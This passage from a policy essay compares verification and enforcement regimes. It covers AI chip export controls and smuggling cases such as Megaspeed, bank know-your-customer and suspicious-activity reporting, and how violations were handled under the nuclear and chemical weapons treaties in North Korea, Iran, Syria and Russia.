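Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, pointed out that under these rules a Chinese company could lawfully rent the computing power of chips it could not buy. They noted that chip controls apply only to the first sale, while a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses and can cut off access. They favoured identity checks on the largest users over an outright ban on such rentals, which they feared would drive customers to providers in other countries.

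In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies could have bought chips almost freely. Most other countries would have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips each over three years, with exceptions for approved companies. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained shut out. The rule also required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and any model weaker than the best published one, so it avoided the question raised in *Bernstein*.

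The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and American allies had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a previous-generation chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

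On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the policy again with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and closed much of the rental gap. Anyone who ships advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide this service have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, unless the customer has an American parent company.

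The repeal removed the entry for model weights from the American control list. As of December 2026, the United States has no specific licence requirement for them, although it controls the hardware more tightly than ever.

The new rule is also more intrusive than a border check. Sellers have to trace who owns their customers, and data centres have to know how much computing each customer uses and who ultimately controls it. The department exempted systems that recommend products or posts to people online, but a data centre relying on that exemption needs to know something about what its customer is computing.

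### Smuggled chips

Khan exploited the fact that goods can pass through several hands after a lawful first sale, and the evidence of chip smuggling concerns the same weakness. According to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because such gaps can have innocent causes, as the many mismatches in the chemical trade figures suggest. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company data, and found restricted chips reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported Nvidia's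 view that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket".

The largest known case involves Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that it bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Investigators suspect that it also smuggled some into China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes warning signs from the start. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States extended its controls to Chinese companies abroad, a new Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, although the company had no customers or experience of running data centres. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash.

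Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified about this to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. He also said that chips often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months, and that at some point Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look in all the boxes. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, according to his account in *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026).

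A state that kept IAEA inspectors away from sealed containers would have to answer to the agency's Board, whereas Nvidia could only stop selling to Megaspeed. McGuire writes that even after Megaspeed went on the list in June 2025, it reportedly kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. He blames this partly on leaving enforcement to private companies, which earn money from the sales they are supposed to question. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Congress is considering several bills to tighten the controls, including one that would have chips report their location.

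### How far the chip controls have worked

The state of China's own chip industry is the best evidence that the controls work. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate the power supply of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, and sales estimates to work out which chips it probably holds. They estimated that its computing capacity equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

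A comparison of two sites is weak evidence about two countries, but national production figures support it. Epoch AI, the research group that published the Horinger estimate, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. It attributes the gap largely to controls on fast memory and on the machines that print the finest circuits. About a third of Huawei's estimated chips rely on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

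These figures measure what China can make, but Chinese developers use a good deal more than that. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China total more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is almost nine times the 170 megawatts of chips now running at that site, according to *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026). Nobody has a reliable count, and McGuire complained that Huang's testimony did not supply one. But if these estimates are even roughly right, smuggling has added substantially to China's computing power.

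The controls have kept China well behind, even though they have leaked badly. Some of the leakage was lawful, since Chinese companies could rent chips abroad until November 2026. The controls may also have given China more reason to build its own chip industry, although Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to catch up before 2030.

The controls on chipmaking machines seem to have worked better than those on finished chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines. Each is about the size of a bus, and the Dutch government has never allowed one to be exported to China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million AI chips this year, and a smuggler can hide a chip in a suitcase.

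## Know-your-customer rules: banks as monitors of their clients

Under export controls, governments expect sellers such as Nvidia to look into their customers. Banks have had a similar job for half a century. Governments want them to spot money laundering, which means moving criminal money through accounts, companies or purchases until it looks lawful, as well as money on its way to terrorists or to countries under sanctions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed copying banks' know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out computing power. Of the four regimes, these rules have the weakest evidence of success.

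### From opening an account to a secret report

Suppose Maria and her brother own a company that runs a restaurant in Ohio, and they want to open a bank account for the company. The bank first identifies its client, the company, by taking its name, address and tax number and checking them, for example against the registration papers. For a personal account, the bank would take Maria's name, date of birth, address and Social Security number, and probably look at her driving licence.

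A company can hide the people behind it, so the bank also has to identify its "beneficial owners". Under a US Treasury rule from 2016, these are everyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company, plus one person who runs it. Five partners with 20 per cent each would all fall below the ownership threshold. The bank checks that the people named as beneficial owners exist, but it may normally take the word of the person opening the account that they are the owners.

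The bank then rates the client's risk. A restaurant gets a higher rating because it takes a lot of cash, and regular transfers to a country with weak controls would also raise the rating. The bank asks higher-risk clients more questions and monitors them more closely.

Once the account is open, the bank reports any cash transaction above $10,000, even if nothing about it looks odd. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* explains that smaller transactions on the same day are added together, even at different branches. The bank's software also compares payments with the client's usual pattern. If the restaurant normally deposits $4,000 a week and then wires $60,000 to Cyprus, the software raises an alert. An employee looks at the account and may ask Maria for an invoice.

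If the payment still looks suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that collects them. Banks generally have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and must do so within 30 days of noticing them if they can name a suspect. The bank commits a crime if it tells Maria about the report. Because she doesn't know the report exists, she cannot correct mistakes in it, whereas a factory manager can dispute a chemical inspector's draft findings before the team leaves. She also cannot sue the bank over the report, because the law protects banks that file them.

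### How American law came to allow it

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because banks kept uneven records and Americans were using foreign accounts to evade the law. Several bank customers, a bank, the California Bankers Association and the American Civil Liberties Union sued over its rules on keeping records and reporting large cash transactions. A lower court upheld most of the act but blocked the requirement to report domestic transactions because it thought this violated the Fourth Amendment.

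In *California Bankers Assn. v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld those reports too. The justices reasoned that making a bank keep records is not a search, because the government has not yet looked at anything. They upheld the cash reports because the banks had little privacy of their own and the customers had not shown that they made any transactions large enough to report. Justice Lewis Powell voted with the majority but warned that wider reporting could at some point intrude on legitimate privacy. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, writing that "a person is defined by the checks he writes".

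The Court addressed the customers' own rights two years later in *United States v. Miller* (1976). After a fire in a Georgia warehouse exposed an illegal whiskey distillery, federal agents used grand jury subpoenas to get the bank records of the tenant, Mitch Miller. The two banks did not tell him. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect him, because the records belonged to the banks and he had voluntarily revealed the information to their staff, taking the risk that they would pass it on.

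This reasoning is called the third-party doctrine, and in 1979 the Court extended it to the phone numbers people dial. It suits a regime that relies on private companies, because a law can oblige a company to collect information that officials can then obtain without a warrant. Its weak point is the assumption that people share this information voluntarily. Justice William Brennan objected in *Miller* that people cannot take part in modern economic life without a bank account. The Court had treated liquor dealers and gunsellers as consenting to inspection because they chose their trade, but hardly anyone chooses to have a bank account in the way a dealer chooses a trade.

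Congress restored some protection in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. Federal agencies that want a person's bank records must normally use a subpoena, a warrant or a formal written request. They must usually tell the customer, who then has at least ten days to object in court. But the act largely exempts grand jury subpoenas, the kind that agents used against Miller. It also exempts the reports that banks must file, and it does not bind state or local police.

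A 1992 law authorised a requirement that banks report suspicious activity, and banks have sent these reports to FinCEN since 1996. In 1998 bank regulators proposed know-your-customer rules, but they withdrew them after public protest. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, section 326 of the Patriot Act ordered the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. The resulting rules, which are narrower than the 1998 proposal, took effect in 2003 and also require banks to keep the identifying details for five years after an account closes.

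The Supreme Court first narrowed the third-party doctrine substantially in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of phone location records on Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, with a court order that required less than probable cause. The records contained 12,898 location points, about 100 a day. The Court held, five to four, that the FBI needed a warrant even though the records belonged to phone companies. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a phone reveals its owner's movements automatically and in great detail, and that people do not share this information voluntarily in any meaningful sense.

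Much of that is also true of card payments, which show where people shop, travel and see a doctor. However, Roberts said that the decision left *Miller* in place, and lower courts still apply it to financial records. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on it in a case about tax officials' demand for records on more than 14,000 customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. Most of bank customers' legal protection therefore comes from a statute, which Congress could repeal.

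### Who reads the reports

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from the early years of the Bank Secrecy Act, and Congress never tied it to inflation. Since $10,000 then would be worth well over $70,000 today, the rule now covers much smaller transactions in real terms than it originally did.

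The reports go into a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search for official purposes without a warrant. In the 2025 fiscal year they ran 63.9 million searches, or about 175,000 a day. They ran 2.5 million of these through FinCEN's own search tool. Some federal agencies ran the other 61.4 million, most of them probably automated, through a direct connection to the data.

Banks must report large cash transactions and suspected crimes to the government. This is close to requiring hotels to send their register entries straight to the police, which would have made the Los Angeles hotel register much more oppressive. Records of ordinary payments stay with the bank unless officials ask for them.

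FinCEN can also ask thousands of banks at once whether they have dealt with a particular suspect, provided the agency requesting the search has credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN sent 1,065 such requests in the same year, covering 6,883 suspects, and received 64,259 matches. Banks still have to search everybody's accounts, but officials learn only about people they already suspect.

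### Why most alarms are false

Take a bank with a million clients, of whom 100 launder money. Its software catches 90 per cent of the launderers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 launderers, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 honest clients. The share of flagged clients who are launderers is:

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 per cent

More than 99 out of every 100 alarms are false because launderers are so rare, even though the software judges about 99 per cent of clients correctly. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of honest clients, it would still flag about 1,000 of them, and 8 per cent of the alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right, it could flag only about one honest client in 11,000.

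Human review makes the reports much more accurate. If the bank's analysts dismiss 95 per cent of the false alarms and keep 90 per cent of the true ones, the bank reports 81 launderers and about 500 honest people, so roughly one report in seven identifies a launderer. To achieve this, however, the analysts have to look through the accounts of 9,999 people who did nothing wrong.

Nuclear inspectors can use a much less accurate test because they watch so few sites. A 5 per cent false-alarm rate means one needless investigation a year across 20 large plants, but 50,000 across a million bank clients. The people Bostrom imagines, who want to destroy a city, would be even harder to find. If they were one person in a million, a country of 50 million would have 50 of them. The bank's software would flag 45 of them, along with half a million other people.

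Penalties make the problem worse, because regulators punish banks for missing launderers but rarely for reporting honest clients. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiracy to launder money and faced more than $3 billion in penalties, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). Prosecutors said the bank had not monitored about 92 per cent of its transaction volume for six years. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS's American brokerage $125 million, its second penalty against the firm, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

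A bank can protect itself by reporting anything that might later look bad. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this in 2011 and called it "crying wolf". In his model, if fines for not reporting are high enough, banks file so many weak reports that investigators can no longer tell which ones matter. Compliance officers at several banks told Jensen, Hansen and Rose that they call these "defensive reports" (*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, 2025).

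In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging banks by how useful their anti-money-laundering programmes are instead of by technical compliance. In the proposal, FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026) adds that banks would get credit for using AI to monitor clients. Better software could reduce false alarms, but it might do so by examining everyone's payments more closely.

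### Whether the reports reduce crime

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, gives the harshest estimate, that the controls affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures. Criminals make about $3 trillion a year, authorities recover about $3 billion of it, and banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or about $100 for every dollar recovered.

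All three figures are uncertain, and Pol says the data are too poor for definitive findings. Estimates of criminal money are especially weak. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* traces the most quoted one, 2 to 5 per cent of world GDP, to the International Monetary Fund in 1998. For compliance costs, ECAEF's *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing* gives $213.9 billion for 2020 and $274.1 billion for 2022. Those totals match surveys by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and so has some interest in reporting high costs. Banks would also bear some of these costs without the rules, because they check clients to avoid lending to fraudsters.

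The share of criminal proceeds recovered would still be low if Pol's estimates were far off. If authorities recovered five times as much as Pol estimates, and criminals made only a fifth as much, the share would be 2.5 per cent. Ledger Insights cites United Nations statistics from 2009 that put it at about 0.2 per cent.

A better objection is that Pol's ratio covers only the recovery of money, while the controls are also meant to put criminals in prison and discourage crime. Jensen and colleagues tested part of this with data from the 28 countries then in the EU. They compared the number of reports of suspicious activity that each country's banks and other businesses filed between 2006 and 2014 with its money-laundering convictions over the following years. On average, a country had 231 reports and one conviction a year per 100,000 people.

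Jensen and colleagues found that the link between reports and laundering convictions disappeared once they allowed for both numbers rising over time across Europe, so a country that raised its reporting could not count on more convictions. Before that adjustment, more reports seemed to go with more convictions, though with diminishing returns. The link also held when they looked at changes within each country, to account for lasting differences between countries such as their laws. The data are old and cover only convictions for laundering, so they would miss a drug dealer who was caught with the help of a bank report but convicted only of dealing.

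Nazzari and Reuter's *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025) reviewed the wider evidence and found no sign that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. Price is a useful clue because professional launderers should be able to charge more if the controls are working well. Peter Reuter, a criminologist at the University of Maryland, called the global results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched" in the university's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*.

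The banks are partly to blame. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarises the review, reports that virtually every large American and western European bank has paid fines for laundering failures, often over violations that involved its board of directors. Large fines did not lower the banks' share prices and may have raised them. Launderers can be profitable clients, so banks have a conflict of interest much like Nvidia's with Megaspeed. The fines seem large enough to make banks file defensive reports, but not to make them turn away lucrative criminals.

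The defenders' best evidence comes from investigators. Guy Ficco, the head of criminal investigation at the US tax agency, said in a statement quoted by Accounting Today that bank filings are "often the first signal that something isn't right". His agents searched the database in 94 per cent of their cases in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN. But only 11.7 per cent of the investigations they opened that year began with a filing, so the reports mostly help with suspects investigators have already found. The reports are still valuable because they can reveal an unknown account or show where the money went, and Nazzari and Reuter agree that the system helps to convict serious criminals.

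The FBI's figures are similar. It linked 38.8 per cent of its active investigations into complex financial crime, and 15.1 per cent of those into international terrorism, to bank reports. A link may not mean much, however, because millions of innocent businesses also appear in the cash reports.

Deterrence is harder to judge, because the European study measured what happens when banks file more reports, not what would happen if they filed none. Laundering would presumably be much easier if banks accepted large amounts of cash from anonymous clients. The evidence is therefore consistent with basic identification and record-keeping doing some good while the latest million reports do very little. This gives the argument from precedent only weak support, because the basic checks are also the less intrusive part of the rules.

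### Closed accounts and seized money

A bank that is uneasy about a client often finds it cheapest to close the account. It may do so without giving a reason, partly because an explanation could reveal a secret report. Banks in Britain closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 in 2016–17, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. Suspicion of crime was only one reason, and nobody knows how many of these clients had done anything wrong. Banks also cut ties with whole countries. South Sudan has had trouble getting international finance because it cannot meet the Financial Action Task Force's standards.

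Governments have begun to address unexplained account closures. For contracts made since April 2026, British banks must give 90 days' notice and a reason before closing an account, with exceptions where they suspect serious crime. In September 2026 American regulators told banks that they may tell a client that a closure relates to suspected fraud, as long as they do not reveal whether a suspicious activity report exists. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out that the law already allowed this, so banks had sometimes withheld explanations out of caution.

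The cash rule has hurt honest people more directly. Splitting up deposits to avoid the $10,000 report is a crime even if the money is lawful. In 2013 tax agents seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa and regularly deposited less than $10,000 at a time. They did not charge her, and the government dropped its claim the following year. A Treasury watchdog later found that about nine in ten of the similar seizures it sampled involved lawfully earned money. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures by the tax agency to money from an illegal source or money that someone split up to conceal another crime.

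### New uses for old records

The bank rules have gained new aims every decade or so, though few people would object to any one of them. The nuclear inspectors' agreement, by contrast, limits inspectors to one "exclusive purpose". Congress wrote the bank rules to combat tax evasion and organised crime, then extended them to drug money in the 1980s and terrorism in 2001. FinCEN now also lists sanctions on Iran, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children among its priorities.

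Some uses of bank monitoring have been much more contentious. In 2024 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee reported that Bank of America had given the FBI a list of customers who had used its cards in the Washington area around the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The FBI had no warrant or subpoena. The committee also found that FinCEN had passed banks a document that suggested searching payment messages for words such as "Trump" and "MAGA". Those searches would have covered what customers wrote as well as whom they paid.

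In May 2026 President Trump extended the rules to immigration through an executive order. The White House's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026) told the Treasury to warn banks about clients without permission to work and to propose stronger customer checks. It listed an individual taxpayer identification number as a possible warning sign. The tax agency issues these numbers to people who owe tax but cannot get a Social Security number, many of them unauthorised immigrants. The order argues that clients without work permission bring risks of fraud and unpaid loans.

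FinCEN proposed the new rule on 17 November, with comments due by 19 January 2027. *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the rule would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work permission when other risk factors justify it. Banks could no longer accept a taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number when they identify a company's owners. WilmerHale warns that Congress, the states or a future administration may investigate whether banks passed information to immigration officers.

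Regulators sometimes drop plans to expand the rules. In 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying details on much smaller cross-border transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. But the expansions that did take effect needed little public consent. Judge and Kashyap (2024) write that the American regime affects everyone who uses financial services and gets very little public debate. They add that it can limit civil liberties, often in ways that are hard to see. Clients put up with the regime, but many of them don't know that the reports exist.

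### Registers of company owners

Launderers often hide behind companies, so governments have also tried to record who owns them. Under a 2018 EU directive, anyone could use national registers to look up a beneficial owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake in the company. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down this public access in a case from Luxembourg. It held that strangers could use the registers to build a picture of somebody's wealth, and that this serious interference with privacy was not strictly necessary to fight laundering.

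After the ruling, police, tax authorities and banks could still use the registers, and the judges accepted that journalists and campaigners against financial crime have a legitimate interest in doing so. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed public access within days, which temporarily shut out journalists too. A 2024 directive then required member states to give them access again.

Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies in the United States had to report their owners to FinCEN, which would share the information with officials and, if the client agreed, with banks, but not with the public. Reporting began in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies and owners, and it made the exemption permanent in August 2026. In *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, the Treasury calls the old requirement burdensome for millions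 of law-abiding business owners and promises to delete what Americans had already filed. Only some foreign companies still have to report, and only about their foreign owners.

The European court only restricted who could see the ownership information, while the Treasury stopped collecting most of it. The Treasury's change spares honest owners some paperwork, but it also helps anyone who wants an anonymous company. Nazzari and Reuter cite wealthy countries' failure to apply parts of their own system as one of the main reasons for its poor results. American banks still have to ask their corporate clients who owns them (Sanneh 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*), but they now have no federal register of American owners to check the answers against.

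## What happened after violations were found

A government can fine a bank that ignores money laundering, but inspectors who catch a state breaking a weapons treaty can only report it, because nobody has that kind of power over a government. Enforcing a treaty takes three steps, which people often don't distinguish when they say that a treaty worked or failed. Somebody has to detect the breach, a body with authority has to agree that it is one, and other states have to penalize the violator.

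The IAEA's Board of Governors votes on whether a state has broken its nuclear safeguards agreement, and the OPCW's member states can make a similar judgement in chemical cases. Both organisations rely on the UN Security Council for sanctions that bind every country. The Council needs nine votes out of 15 to impose them, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them.

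### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, all in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant to check. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the ratio of the two shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in at least three different years. The waste also did not match the declared plutonium, so there was probably more, but inspectors could not tell whether it amounted to grams or kilograms. American satellite photographs then showed two undeclared sites that looked like waste stores.

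On 9 February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of the two sites, and the Board backed him on 25 February. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council. Detecting the breach and agreeing that it had occurred had taken less than a year. But on 11 May the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider and to let inspectors do their work, and China still abstained.

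North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors make the measurements that could have shown how much plutonium it had produced earlier. American officials considered bombing the site, but the two countries reached a deal that October. North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month. In February 2003 the IAEA's Board of Governors again reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

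North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, 14 years after inspectors found a discrepancy in its plutonium declaration. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme five days after the test.

### Iran before and after the strikes

An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA soon established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years. Its Board did not formally find a breach until September 2005, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. The sanctions helped bring Iran to a nuclear agreement.

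Under the July 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and uranium and applied the Additional Protocol in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the deal gave Iran too much and that its verification was weak. Iran therefore faced sanctions again without having broken the deal. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits. It stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021 and by April was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

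The Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement again on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel started bombing that morning, and the United States later joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

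The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but also ended most of the monitoring. Before the strikes, inspectors had routine access to Iran's enrichment work for 23 years and carried out hundreds of inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* By November 2025 inspectors were back at many undamaged sites. That month the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

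The missing uranium is the most serious problem. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency defines a significant quantity as 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran had more than ten. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but they have not seen it for about a year and a half.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. After a ceasefire in April, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June, described in the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Iran reaffirmed that it would never develop nuclear weapons, and the United States promised to end sanctions. Both sides agreed that Iran's enriched uranium would at least be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. They gave themselves 60 days to negotiate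 a final deal, but fighting broke out again within two weeks, and the deadline passed on 17 August without one.

On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against. Action by the Council is unlikely because both can veto it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In the following quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said talks could resume on the basis of the memorandum, while a naval commander said the Strait of Hormuz remained closed (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026).

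Iran's ambassador to the IAEA blamed the attackers for the loss of monitoring and said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran has also told the agency that it cannot discuss inspections while President Trump threatens its nuclear sites, and has complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). Iran is still legally required to admit inspectors, who say they are ready to return. But a government that expects to be bombed has an obvious reason not to reveal where its uranium is, even if it has no plan to build a weapon.

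### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014, during a civil war. The threat of force therefore achieved a lot when combined with inspections and an agreement that Russia supported.

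Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. OPCW specialists spent ten years asking about gaps in it, and by late 2024 they had listed 26 problems and resolved seven. Government forces also kept using chemical weapons. They dropped chlorine on Talmenes in April 2014, and a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed about 90 people.

The Security Council had set up a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to name those responsible. In August 2016 the investigators blamed Syrian forces for two chlorine attacks, including the one on Talmenes. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. That October the investigators blamed Syria for the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of which has a veto there, voted to let the organisation's own staff identify attackers. In 2020 its investigators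 blamed the Syrian air force for further attacks, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States launched missile strikes on Syria in 2017, and did so again with Britain and France in 2018. These were heavier penalties, but the Council had not authorised them and they did not end the programme.

After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government invited the inspectors in. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have had some connection with chemical weapons, compared with the 27 Assad had declared. Not every suspected site will turn out to have been part of the programme, but the estimate supports the inspectors' long-standing doubts. They had known for years that the declaration was wrong, but could not determine the extent of the errors while Assad controlled their access.

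### Russia and Novichok

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. On 4 March 2018 somebody used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died in July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent. OPCW laboratories had confirmed in April that British scientists had identified the agent correctly, but the organisation did not say who had used it.

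Britain and its allies acted without waiting for a collective finding. More than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats within weeks, and the United States imposed sanctions in August 2018. But on 20 August 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok agent, and the OPCW confirmed it on 6 October. The European Union and Britain sanctioned six Russian officials and a research institute.

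In October 2021, 45 countries questioned Russia through the treaty's consultation procedure. Russia denied involvement and sent back questions of its own. No country asked for a challenge inspection, and the OPCW has never formally found that Russia carried out either poisoning. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in a vote in November 2023. In December 2025, a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin had authorised the Salisbury attack, and Britain sanctioned Russia's entire military intelligence service.

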